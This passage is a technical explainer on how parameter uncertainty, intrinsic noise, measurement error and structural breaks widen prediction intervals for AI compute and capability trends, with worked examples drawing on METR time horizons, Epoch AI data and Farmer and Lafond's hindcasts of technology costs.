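# Parameter uncertainty and intrinsic noise in forecasts of AI compute and capability trends

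## The sources of error in a trend forecast

A trend forecast takes a quantity that has grown at a roughly steady rate and extends that growth to later dates. It is one of the main methods for forecasting AI, and Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list it alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research institute RAND. The method requires only a record of the quantity's past growth, not a theory of why it grows. Estimating how far the future may fall from the trend line is harder than extending the line, because the forecast is subject to several kinds of error that have different remedies.

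### From a series to a forecast

Computing power grows by multiplication, so forecasters plot its logarithm. One unit on a base-10 logarithmic scale is a factor of ten, or an order of magnitude (OOM), and a quantity that grows by the same factor every year traces a straight line:

log₁₀ C(t) = a + b·t

Here C is the quantity, t is the date in years, a is the level at the date chosen as zero, and b is the slope, in OOM per year. The forecaster fits a and b to the data, usually by least squares, and extends the line past the last data point. The lead time is the time from that point to the forecast date. The line gives a level for any future date and a doubling time of (log₁₀ 2)/b ≈ 0.301/b years.

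*Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts growth in the compute used to train frontier language models at 0.7 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, which is a factor of five, or a doubling every 5.2 months. If that rate holds for three years, training compute will grow by 2.1 OOM, to about 126 times today's level.

Three series supply most of the data for such forecasts. The first is **training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each data point gives one model's release date and operation count, though outsiders often have to estimate the count. Epoch AI's slope comes from a frontier series, which includes only the leading systems at each date, in this case the top five language models by compute. Training compute at this frontier has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020.

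The **time horizon** measures capability in units of human working time. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. A single data point takes a good deal of work. METR's current public method uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length t; for 29% of tasks an expert's value stands in. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the AI then makes six independent attempts at each task, and METR fits a logistic curve to its probability of success p:

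ln[p/(1 − p)] = α − β·log₂ t

At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is t = 2^(α/β), which is about four minutes for GPT-4. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian stress in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) that this calculation does not use the release date. The exponential growth on METR's chart is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228 tasks. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds far longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update shows some capabilities continuing to grow exponentially.

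The **Epoch Capabilities Index** (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number per model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, which places each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. The method fits all the capabilities and difficulties together to best match the known scores. The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and a model's value can shift when new results for other models come in. The index already rises roughly in a straight line, lately by 14 points a year, so forecasters don't take its logarithm. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to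 about one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings a year, the same pace as METR's own series since 2023.

### Five kinds of error

Parameter uncertainty arises because the line's constants are estimated from limited data, and different data would have given different constants. When METR (2026) released its enlarged set of 228 tasks, it reported a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, with a confidence interval from 107 to 161 days. After three years, growth at the fast end of that interval leads to a time horizon about eleven times as long as growth at the slow end.

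Even a forecaster who knew a trend's exact slope would make errors because of intrinsic noise, the irregular variation in progress around the trend. For example, according to Epoch AI, the computing power that a dollar of AI chip spending buys has grown by an average of 49% a year since 2023. That average describes neither part of the period well, because computing power per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as a new generation of chips, Blackwell, took over the market.

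Measurement error is the gap between a system's recorded value and its true one, and it is large in the time-horizon series. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 is 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes. Its estimate for the successor, Opus 4.6, is 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and so left little evidence to set an upper bound. Opus 4.6 scored twice as high as a rival released two months earlier. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact.

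An error of this kind that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human task times through METR's analysis. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but doubling times shifted by less than 10% in every variation tried. The analysis left one possible bias untested. If METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, the error would grow along the series and change the slope.

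Forecasts also go wrong when a trend has a structural break, which is a lasting change in its slope or level. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate for two more years would have been too high by a factor of nearly six, even with a precise measurement of that rate.

The last source of error is the assumed shape of the curve. METR compared linear, hyperbolic and exponential growth on its data up to March 2025, and the exponential fitted much better. It did not adopt a logistic curve, which rises exponentially and then levels off, because it saw no sign of slowing. But the early part of a logistic curve looks exponential, so a good exponential fit so far does not rule out a ceiling later, and small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of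 that ceiling.

The shape of a trend also depends on the scale used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so a rise in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement. This matters a great deal for a claim that AI is "accelerating", but less for a forecast of METR's next published figure, which can be right or wrong even if doublings don't all represent the same amount of improvement.

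### What prediction intervals leave out

The statistician Rob Hyndman drew up a similar list for time series of every sort, in a post that R-bloggers carried as *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014). Hyndman names four sources of uncertainty:

- random error, the scatter that remains around any fitted model;
- error in estimating the model's parameters;
- doubt about which model best describes the past;
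- doubt about whether the process behind the past data will carry on unchanged.

The first two sources are intrinsic noise and parameter uncertainty, the third covers the shape of the curve, and the fourth covers future breaks. Measurement error is not listed separately. In practice it becomes part of the random error term, which matters little when records are accurate but a lot when a single value can be wrong by a factor of two. Free Range Stats' *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) adds a fifth source, the settings that fix a model's structure, such as how many past values it uses.

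Prediction intervals should account for all the sources of error listed, but according to Hyndman they generally account only for the random error. When Hyndman and colleagues checked a common family of forecasting models against data held back from the fit, intervals labelled 95% contained between 71% and 87% of the outcomes. *Prediction Intervals* (Chatfield, 1998) had described the same habit, in which forecasters pick the best-fitting model and compute the interval as if that model were true. The errors included can also depend on the software function used. Hyndman's example is a random walk with drift, a series that moves each period by a constant plus a random step. In one widely used package, one function ignores the uncertainty in the constant and another includes it, so two forecasters with the same data and the same model can publish intervals of different widths.

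### Confidence bands and prediction intervals

Charts of AI trends often show a shaded band around the line. This is usually a confidence band, which gives a range for the line itself. It is easy to mistake for a prediction interval, which gives a range for a new observation, such as the next model, and has to be wider.

The difference is plain in the simplest case, where n models scatter independently around a fixed line with standard deviation s. At a date t\* the two variances are:

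line: s²·[1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

new model: s² + s²·[1/n + (t\* − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

where the tᵢ are the models' release dates and t̄ is their average. Take 20 models at even intervals with a scatter of 0.3 OOM. At the end of the data the 95% confidence band is about ±0.25 OOM, while the 95% prediction interval is about ±0.64. Only some 56% of new models would land inside the band. With 80 models over the same period the band narrows to ±0.13 OOM and catches about a third of them, while the prediction interval barely changes, at ±0.60. The better the data, the worse the confidence band serves as a forecast of the next model.

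Kwa and colleagues, for example, computed the band on METR's original chart with a bootstrap, which draws many new data sets at random from the original, with repetition, and refits the trend line to each. The spread of the refitted lines indicates how uncertain the original line is. They resampled task families, tasks and attempts, so the band shows where the line might have run if METR had tested the same models on other tasks. It does not account for the chance that the next model will be unusually strong or weak, so a model outside the band is not evidence that the trend has changed.

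Ho and colleagues estimate frontier progress at 0.55 units a year on their original scale, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, the uncertainty in this slope alone gives a gain of 1.35 to 2.0 units. That range is for the trend line, and individual models will scatter around it. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it does not account for what drives the trend.

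### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance puts parameter uncertainty and intrinsic noise into one sum:

Var(future | data) = E[Var(future | parameters)] + Var(E[future | parameters])

The first term, intrinsic noise, measures how much the outcome would still vary if the slope and the other constants were fixed, averaged over the values those constants might have. The second term, parameter uncertainty, measures how much the expected outcome differs across those values. All the probabilities on the right-hand side are conditional on the observed data.

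Suppose the present level of training compute is known and its slope is either 0.6 or 0.8 OOM a year, with equal probability. Suppose also that the noise at a lead time of three years has a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM under either slope. The noise then contributes 0.3² = 0.09 to the variance of the forecast. Expected growth over the three years is 1.8 OOM under the lower slope and 2.4 under the higher, each 0.3 away from their average of 2.1, so uncertainty about the slope also contributes 0.09. The total variance is 0.18, so the standard deviation is 0.42 OOM, or a factor of about 2.7.

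A forecaster who used the average slope and counted only the noise would publish a 95% interval of 2.1 ± 0.59 OOM. It would contain the outcome about 83% of the time, within the range Hyndman found in practice. The equal split between slope and noise is specific to this lead time. At one year, the two slopes' predictions differ by only 0.2 OOM, and the slope term is 0.01.

More data reduces uncertainty about the slope but not the intrinsic noise. If data from further models raised the probability of the higher slope to 90%, the slope term would fall from 0.09 to about 0.03. The noise term would stay at 0.09, so even perfect knowledge of the slope would leave a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. Adding test tasks makes the measurement of each model more accurate, but it doesn't make progress from one model to the next more regular. When METR doubled its stock of tasks longer than eight hours,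 the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

The split between parameter uncertainty and intrinsic noise always depends on the model. If we fit a straight line to chip performance per dollar, the flat stretch before mid-2024 and the jump after it count as noise. A model that includes chip generations would explain much of both, but forecasting with it also requires predicting when the next generation will arrive and how good it will be, so some of the variance returns as uncertainty about new parameters. Similarly, the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared, while models without that ability have improved by 6 points a year. If we fit one line to the whole series, this difference counts as scatter, but if we allow a break in the line,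 it counts as a change of slope.

Forecasters can also apply the same law to the choice between models. If a straight line predicts growth of 2.1 OOM and an equally credible model with a slowdown predicts 1.5, the disagreement adds 0.09 to the variance, as much as the noise or the slope did in the example. An interval computed from the straight line alone leaves this term out.

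## How forecast error grows when shocks last

The three-year example above took the size of the noise as given. To work out how noise and slope error grow with lead time, a forecaster has to decide how long shocks last. Suppose a company finishes a large data centre a year early and trains a model with compute above the trend. Its later models will probably build on that higher level rather than drop back to the old line. If every shock is permanent, the series is a random walk with drift, and its forecast error has a simple formula.

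Sampson (1991), in *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals*, derived the formula for economic time series. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, applied it to technology and tested it on the cost histories of 53 products, including transistors and beer.

### Deriving the formula

Let y be the logarithm of the quantity of interest, such as training compute, with one value a year. In a random walk with drift, each value equals the previous one plus a constant and a random shock:

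y_t = y_(t−1) + b + n_t

The constant b is the slope, which statisticians call the drift in this model. The shocks n are independent of each other and follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation K. Adding up the changes over the next h years gives the outcome:

y_(t+h) = y_t + b·h + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+h))

The forecaster knows the latest value y_t but has only an estimate of the slope, b̂. The best guess for every future shock is zero, so the forecast is:

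ŷ_(t+h) = y_t + b̂·h

This forecast starts from the last data point, not from a line through the middle of the data. Subtracting it from the outcome removes y_t and leaves the error:

error = h·(b − b̂) + (n_(t+1) + … + n_(t+h))

One part is the mistake in the slope multiplied by the lead time, and the other is the sum of the future shocks. The shocks are independent, so their variances add up to h·K². The slope estimate is the average of m past yearly changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. Multiplying the slope by h multiplies its variance by h², which gives h²·K²/m. The mistake in the slope comes only from past shocks and so is independent of future ones. The total is therefore a plain sum:

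Var(error) = K²·(h + h²/m)

The h term inside the brackets comes from intrinsic noise, and the h²/m term comes from parameter uncertainty. Noise variance grows in proportion to the lead time because independent shocks partly cancel. An error in the estimated slope pushes the forecast in the same direction every year, so the variance it adds grows with the square of the lead time.

Parameter uncertainty's share of the variance is:

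(h²/m) / (h + h²/m) = h/(m + h)

K cancels out, so slope error's share of the variance is the same for a smooth series as for an erratic one. The share depends only on the ratio of the lead time to the number of yearly changes, which equals the span of the data in years. Slope error makes up a quarter of the variance when the lead time is a third of the span, half when the lead time equals the span, and more than half at longer lead times.

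### A worked example

This example uses a series with yearly noise of K = 0.3 OOM and a span of T = 6 years, so m = 6 and K² = 0.09. Variances are in squared OOM.

| Lead time | Noise variance | Slope variance | Slope's share | Standard deviation | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.18 | 0.06 | 25% | 0.49 OOM | 3.1 |
| 6 years | 0.54 | 0.54 | 50% | 1.04 OOM | 10.9 |
| 12 years | 1.08 | 2.16 | 67% | 1.80 OOM | 63 |

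An outcome one standard deviation from the six-year forecast would be about eleven times the predicted level or about one eleventh of it.

Epoch AI's slope of 0.7 OOM a year for training compute gives growth of 4.2 OOM, or nearly 16,000-fold, over six years. The 95% prediction interval is 4.2 ± 2.0 OOM, or about 150-fold to about 1.7 million-fold. The values of K and T are only illustrative, but an interval this wide is normal when a forecast extends a short, noisy record by its own length.

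A forecaster who accounted only for the noise would do fairly well at first. An interval labelled 95% would contain the outcome 91% of the time at two years, 83% at six years and 74% at twelve. This shortfall is easy to miss because the interval still widens with lead time and so looks cautious.

A longer record reduces forecast error but cannot eliminate it. If the data covered 12 years instead of six, the standard deviation at a lead time of six years would fall from 1.04 to 0.90 OOM (from a factor of 10.9 to 7.9). Even if the slope were known exactly, it would still be 0.73 OOM (a factor of 5.4).

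### Why the forecast is a median

The formula describes errors in the logarithm, and converting a logarithm back into a level requires choosing which average to report. Farmer and Lafond report the median. If the logarithm is normally distributed, its mean is also its median, and half of the outcomes remain above that point after conversion. Ten to the power of the forecast is therefore the median level.

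The mean level is higher than the median, because an outcome 1 OOM above the forecast adds far more to an average than an outcome 1 OOM below takes away. The gap grows with the variance. In the worked example, the mean is 1.9 times the median at two years, about 18 times at six years and roughly 5,400 times at twelve. By then the mean depends on a few enormous outcomes, and the actual level has only about a 2% chance of exceeding it.

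When costs are falling, the mean gives even odder results. Far enough ahead, the expected cost starts to rise and keeps rising without limit, even for a technology that has become cheaper every year. This happens because the logarithm of the median falls in proportion to lead time, while slope uncertainty adds to the logarithm of the mean in proportion to the square of lead time. The median avoids this problem and does not require an estimate of K, but someone who needs the expected cost of a project cannot simply use the median instead.

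### Why more models do not sharpen the slope

The slope estimate is the average of the yearly changes. When we add those changes together, every value except the first and the last cancels:

b̂ = [(y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) + … + (y_(m+1) − y_m)] / m = (y_(m+1) − y₁) / m

So the estimate depends only on two points and the time between them. For example, frontier training compute has risen 4 OOM since 2020. Dividing that by about six years gives 0.67 OOM a year, close to Epoch AI's fitted slope.

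More frequent data does not make the estimated slope more precise. If we split each year into months, each monthly shock has a variance of K²/12, and six years contain 72 of them. The average monthly change then has a variance of K²/864. Converting it to a yearly rate multiplies the variance by 144, which gives K²/6, the same as with yearly data. In the worked example, the standard error of the slope is 0.3/√6 ≈ 0.12 OOM a year, whether the six-year record contains seven models or seven hundred.

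Extra models narrowed the confidence band in the earlier example, where each one scattered independently around a fixed line. In a random walk, a model released in the middle of the period includes the shocks that affected all earlier models, and it adds no information about the slope beyond what the last model provides. Extra models can still reduce measurement error in the first and last values, and they help estimate K.

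Financial economists know this problem well. In *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, Merton (1980) pointed out that even if the expected return on the stock market never changed, estimating it accurately would take a very long history, whereas the variance of returns is much easier to estimate. When Merton dropped the first three years of a sixteen-year record, one estimate of a constant excess return changed by 44%. A longer history helps, but the older the data, the less likely it is that the same slope still applies.

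The conclusion depends on using the date as the only predictor. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out the corresponding formula for costs that fall with experience, measured as the logarithm of cumulative production. If X is the yearly growth in experience and σ is the yearly noise, the variance is:

σ²·[h + (sum of future X)² / (sum of past X²)]

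When experience grows at a constant rate, this reduces to the formula for the random walk with drift. Uneven past growth makes the slope easier to estimate, because the years of fast and slow growth show how strongly costs respond to experience. Halving future growth in experience cuts the forecast variance due to slope error to a quarter, because the slope error is multiplied by that growth. The same algebra would apply to a forecast of capability from training compute. But it would treat future compute as known, just as the forecasts that Lafond and colleagues tested on 51 products treated future experience as known, so uncertainty about future compute would have to be added.

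### When the noise is also an estimate

So far K has been a known number. In practice the forecaster estimates it from the same m yearly changes, as their standard deviation around the average change. A short series may happen to be calm, and its estimated K̂ will then be too small and the intervals too narrow. It may also happen to be rough, but the two mistakes do not offset each other when we measure errors in units of K̂, because dividing by a number that is much too small gives a very large result. Farmer and Lafond show that the expected squared error in these units is:

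E[(error/K̂)²] = [(m − 1)/(m − 3)]·(h + h²/m)

The extra factor is 1.67 for six yearly changes, 1.15 for sixteen and 1.07 for thirty-three. With three changes or fewer, the expected value is infinite. Sampson's version lacks the factor because it uses the true variance.

For an interval, the forecaster replaces the normal distribution with Student's t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails. That distribution already has a variance of (m − 1)/(m − 3), so multiplying by the factor as well would count the same uncertainty twice. With m = 6, the 95% interval extends 2.57 standard deviations either way instead of 1.96, which makes it 31% wider at every lead time. If the 0.3 OOM in the worked example were an estimate, the six-year interval would widen from ±2.0 to ±2.7 OOM. The heavier tails also make the mean level infinite at any lead time, which is another reason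 to report a median.

### Shocks that continue into the next year

The basic model treats each year's shock as independent of the one before. Farmer and Lafond found that good and bad years for technology costs tend to follow one another, so they let part of each shock recur a year later:

y_t = y_(t−1) + b + v_t + θ·v_(t−1)

Here v_t is the new shock, with variance σ², and θ is the fraction of last year's shock that recurs. The standard deviation of a yearly change is still K, with K² = (1 + θ²)·σ². The error variance becomes:

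K²·A\*/(1 + θ²), where A\* = −2θ + [1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²]·(h + h²/m)

Setting θ to zero gives the simpler formula. A positive θ raises the multiplier on (h + h²/m), because shocks that tend to share a direction cancel less. The −2θ term is constant and soon becomes negligible. The error therefore grows with lead time in almost the same pattern as before, but is larger.

With θ = 0.63, the value that Farmer and Lafond eventually chose, the standard deviations in the worked example change as follows:

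| Lead time | Independent shocks | Autocorrelated shocks (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.49 OOM (factor of 3.1) | 0.58 OOM (factor of 3.8) |
| 6 years | 1.04 OOM (factor of 10.9) | 1.35 OOM (factor of 22) |
| 12 years | 1.80 OOM (factor of 63) | 2.37 OOM (factor of 230) |

There is almost no difference at a lead time of one year, so a forecaster who checked the intervals only against next year's results would not notice that those for longer lead times were too narrow.

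Farmer and Lafond change only the interval and leave the central forecast at the last value plus the average past change. They tried using θ to improve the central forecast, but the errors fell by only a few percent, even one year ahead. For intervals based on an estimated K, they combine this variance with the t distribution. In simulations, this approximation is excellent when m is above 30 but less accurate for very short series.

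### The test on past technologies

To check the formula, Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute. Many were industrial chemicals, and the rest included energy sources, computer hardware, household goods, foods and DNA sequencing. They kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. The 13 they removed included crude oil, US corn and nuclear electricity.

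They used hindcasting, which means making forecasts from a past date using only the data up to that date. For each technology and each starting year, they took the latest six annual costs, which give m = 5 yearly changes. From these they estimated the slope and K, forecast the cost in every later year on record, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs. With lead times capped at 20 years, this produced 6,391 forecast errors.

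The raw errors were not comparable because yearly noise ranged from about 2% for US milk to more than a factor of two for DNA sequencing, and because errors should grow with lead time. Farmer and Lafond therefore divided each error by K̂ and by the growth that the formula predicts for its lead time. If the model is right, the rescaled errors from all technologies and lead times should follow the same t distribution.

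Many of the forecasts shared data, so their errors were not independent, and ordinary significance tests would have overstated the evidence. Farmer and Lafond therefore used the model to generate thousands of data sets of the same size. They ran the same hindcasts on each and checked whether the real errors were unusual compared with the simulated ones.

The errors grew with lead time roughly as h + h²/m predicts, up to 20 years. But the basic model, which assumes independent shocks, predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Setting θ to 0.63 made the predicted squared errors match the real ones at nearly every lead time, and the rescaled errors then fell close to a single t distribution. Depending on the measure of distance, 16% to 21% of the simulated data sets deviated from that distribution by more than the real data did, so the real deviation is consistent with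 the model.

Farmer and Lafond chose the value of 0.63 because it reproduced the size of these same errors, so the match in size is not independent evidence for the model. The fact that a single value worked across twenty lead times is stronger evidence. When they estimated θ from the yearly changes of each technology and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, and the tests rejected that value. Many of the records are yearly averages, and averaging alone makes successive changes in a random walk look correlated, by an amount equivalent to a θ of about 0.27. This could explain the lower estimate. The gap between 0.25 and 0.63 may reflect something other than autocorrelation, such as slopes that changed over time. The cause makes little difference to the width of an interval, but it matters to anyone who wants to add those other effects separately.

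Using older data also reduced forecast errors in the test. They fell as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as they would if slopes were constant. If slopes drifted quickly, forecasts from a short recent window would have been more accurate than those from a long one.

Forecasts beyond about 11 years showed signs of bias, with progress slower than predicted, though few of the records are long enough to test this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a later comparison of expert and statistical forecasts for six energy technologies that found the opposite bias, with every method predicting slower cost reductions than occurred.

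Farmer and Lafond also published a forecast of future solar module costs, using 33 yearly changes and a slope of about −10% a year. It gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Its median for 2023 works out at about $0.30 per watt in 2013 prices. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 cost at $0.26 in 2020 prices, or about $0.23 in 2013 prices. That is about a third of a standard deviation below the median, which is a good result for a ten-year forecast, although one outcome can't show that the interval had the right width.

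### Breaks left in the errors

Several of the 53 cost records contain clear structural breaks. Farmer and Lafond neither removed nor modelled them, so their pooled errors include those caused by trends that changed after the date of a hindcast. They concluded that breaks happen, but were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless.

The fitted θ therefore includes an allowance for breaks of the size and frequency found in those technologies, so a forecaster who uses θ = 0.63 and adds a separate allowance for breaks will partly count them twice. Setting θ to zero leaves out both autocorrelation and breaks. In the worked example, raising θ from zero to 0.63 increases the standard deviation at six years from a factor of 11 to a factor of 22.

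This allowance is probably somewhat too small, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that improved over the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts treated as the future. A technology that improved for a decade and then stalled or reversed was more likely to be among the 13 they removed, and extrapolation fails worst in those cases.

Some trends also change slope gradually because the parts of a total fall at different rates. When Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into parts, they found that turbines had become about 4% cheaper a year while the other costs of building a wind farm had not fallen. As turbines become a smaller share of the total cost, that total must fall more slowly, and they expect it to level off at around $35 per megawatt-hour. A random walk fitted to the total would project the past average decline forward indefinitely. Baumgärtner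 and Farmer still rate extrapolation over time and extrapolation over cumulative production as the two best statistical methods known for average global costs.

Frontier training compute also lies outside the range of the test. It grows by 0.7 OOM a year, nearly twice as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing fell, and sequencing improved fastest of the 53 technologies. The assumed noise of 0.3 OOM is larger than that of any of them except sequencing. The test also used unit costs, whereas training compute is a quantity that companies choose to buy. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work suggested that production is more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. If training compute behaves like production, intervals calibrated on costs will be too narrow for it.

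## How the split changes when shocks fade

Forecasters who publish AI trends usually regress the logarithm of the quantity on the release date instead of using a random walk. This assumes that shocks fade, since one model's deviation from the line has no effect on the next model. METR fits its trend line this way, as the forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* explains. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) applies the same method to several AI metrics. From 32 models released between February 2019 and November 2025, it estimates that the length of tasks AI completes 80% of the time doubled every 6.8 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.0 to 7.8 months.

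### The regression formula

With n models and a scatter of σ around the line, the variance behind the earlier prediction interval for a new model, released at date t, is:

σ²·[1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)²/Sxx], where Sxx = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²

The 1 is intrinsic noise, the new model's own deviation from the line. It is the same at every lead time because earlier deviations fade instead of accumulating. The 1/n term is uncertainty about the height of the line at the average release date, t̄. The last term is uncertainty about the slope, and it grows with the square of the distance from t̄. The regression line pivots around t̄, so an error in the slope already shifts the line at the last data point.

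When releases are evenly spaced over a span T, Sxx is close to nT²/12, and a forecast with lead time h lies h + T/2 from the middle. The variance then becomes:

σ²·[1 + (4 + 12h/T + 12h²/T²)/n]

This example uses σ = 0.3 OOM and 30 models, five a year for six years, so Sxx is about 90. The parameter terms are 1/30 + 5²/90 ≈ 0.31 at a lead time of two years and 1/30 + 9²/90 ≈ 0.93 at six years. The last column of the table repeats the standard deviations for lasting shocks with K = 0.3.

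| Lead time | Noise variance | Parameter variance | Parameter share | Standard deviation, fading shocks | Standard deviation, lasting shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | σ² | 0.31σ² | 24% | 0.34 OOM (factor of 2.2) | 0.49 OOM (factor of 3.1) |
| 6 years | σ² | 0.93σ² | 48% | 0.42 OOM (factor of 2.6) | 1.04 OOM (factor of 10.9) |
| 12 years | σ² | 2.53σ² | 72% | 0.56 OOM (factor of 3.7) | 1.80 OOM (factor of 63) |

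With growth of 0.7 OOM a year, the 95% prediction interval at six years is 4.2 ± 0.8 OOM, or about 2,400-fold to 100,000-fold, compared with ±2.0 OOM for lasting shocks.

K and σ are equal here only for illustration. K measures how much yearly changes vary, while σ measures how far yearly values fall from the line. If shocks fade, the difference between two yearly values contains two independent deviations, so a σ of 0.3 would produce yearly changes with a standard deviation of 0.42.

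The parameter shares are close to those for lasting shocks only because the example uses 30 models. With 120 models over the same six years, the parameter terms at a lead time of six years would fall to 0.23σ², or 19% of the variance. When shocks last, adding models within the same period does not reduce uncertainty about the slope.

The formula also requires independent errors and a prediction within the range of the data, according to Penn State's statistics course *SLR Estimation & Prediction*. A forecast always falls outside that range, so it depends on the line continuing unchanged. The textbook section *Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both kinds of trend to visitor numbers to Australia. Both put growth at 0.17 million people a year, but the intervals were much wider for the trend in which shocks last.

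### Why the same rate of growth does not mean the same interval

If the forecaster knew the slope exactly, forecast variance would grow in proportion to lead time when shocks last and stay bounded when they fade. Sampson's *The Effect of Parameter Uncertainty on Forecast Variances and Confidence Intervals* shows that when the parameters are estimated, the variance grows with the square of lead time in both cases. The choice between the two models may therefore matter little for distant forecasts.

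Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, showed that whether shocks last or fade still matters. Two variances can grow at the same rate but differ greatly in size. In the example above, the variance for lasting shocks approaches nT/12 = 15 times the variance for fading shocks as lead time increases, so its interval becomes almost four times as wide.

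Sampson's result also requires the span of the data to stay fixed while the lead time grows. If the record is instead always as long as the lead time, with one observation a year, the variance for fading shocks is about σ²·(1 + 28/h), which falls towards σ² as h grows. The variance for lasting shocks is 2K²h, which rises without limit. Clements and Hendry found that the gap between the models widens in this way whenever the record grows with the lead time, however slowly.

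### Fitting the wrong model

These comparisons apply each model to data it describes correctly. But a forecaster has only one series and may choose the wrong model for it, so Clements and Hendry also worked out what happens when each model is applied to data generated by the other.

If shocks fade, a random-walk forecast starts from the latest value, whose deviation from the trend will soon disappear. Even with a known slope, the forecast's error variance is then 2σ² instead of σ² at every lead time. If shocks last, a regression forecast starts from the fitted trend line, which may be far from the latest value. With 200 observations, the regression's mean squared error is about 28 times that of the random walk one step ahead, but only about 20% larger at very long lead times.

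Using the wrong model distorts the stated uncertainty more. Clements and Hendry simulated series of 100 observations with growth of 2.5% per period and shocks of 5%. When shocks lasted, the regression's average standard error for the growth rate was 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates varied by 0.51 points, twelve times as much. When shocks faded, the random walk overstated the uncertainty, with a standard error of 0.71 points when the true figure was 0.07. In theory, both errors are by a factor on the order of the square root of the number of observations.

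In the 30-model example, if shocks last and K is 0.3, the same calculation gives the slope a standard error of 0.13 OOM a year, while the usual regression formula gives about 0.02. The formula's figure is too low because the fitted line follows the wandering series, which leaves small residuals and makes the data look less noisy than they are. For a forecast six years ahead, the formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.5 OOM, which would contain the outcome about a third of the time. The interval would need to be ±2.3 OOM to reach 95%.

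Real series often lie between the two cases. Clements and Hendry fitted both models to UK national income from 1870 to 1993 and made forecasts 25 to 100 years ahead. The regression's intervals were generally too narrow and the random walk's were too wide.

### Why deviations in AI series are correlated

Deviations from the trend in AI series probably do not fade completely before the next model is released. Models trained in the same period use the same generation of chips, so a late or unusually good generation shifts many of them in the same direction. Successive models from one laboratory also share data centres, training data, code and staff. If Anthropic finds a better training method for one Claude model, it will probably use that method for the next.

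Frontier series have an additional source of correlation over time, because a record stands until a later system beats it. Suppose training compute grows by 0.7 OOM a year and one model lands 0.6 OOM above the trend line. The line takes about ten months to reach that level, and until then the record stays above the line, even if a new model beats it. Using the ten largest models instead of the single largest weakens this effect, since one unusual model then has less influence.

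The time-horizon series is partly a frontier series. When METR moved to its enlarged task set in January 2026, it re-estimated 14 of 33 models and left out some of the others because they were far from the frontier when released.

Shared tests are another source of correlation. METR (2026) notes that the kinds of task common at a given length strongly influence the estimates, and estimates for two models with similar time horizons depend on many of the same tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed for the flat stretch in difficulty across tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, the estimates for six neighbouring models changed substantially, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

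An error shared only by neighbouring models looks like a run of fast or slow progress, whereas an error common to the whole series does not change the slope. METR (2026) points out in a separate note that, because of shared errors, comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the estimates for single models.

### How correlation makes the slope look too certain

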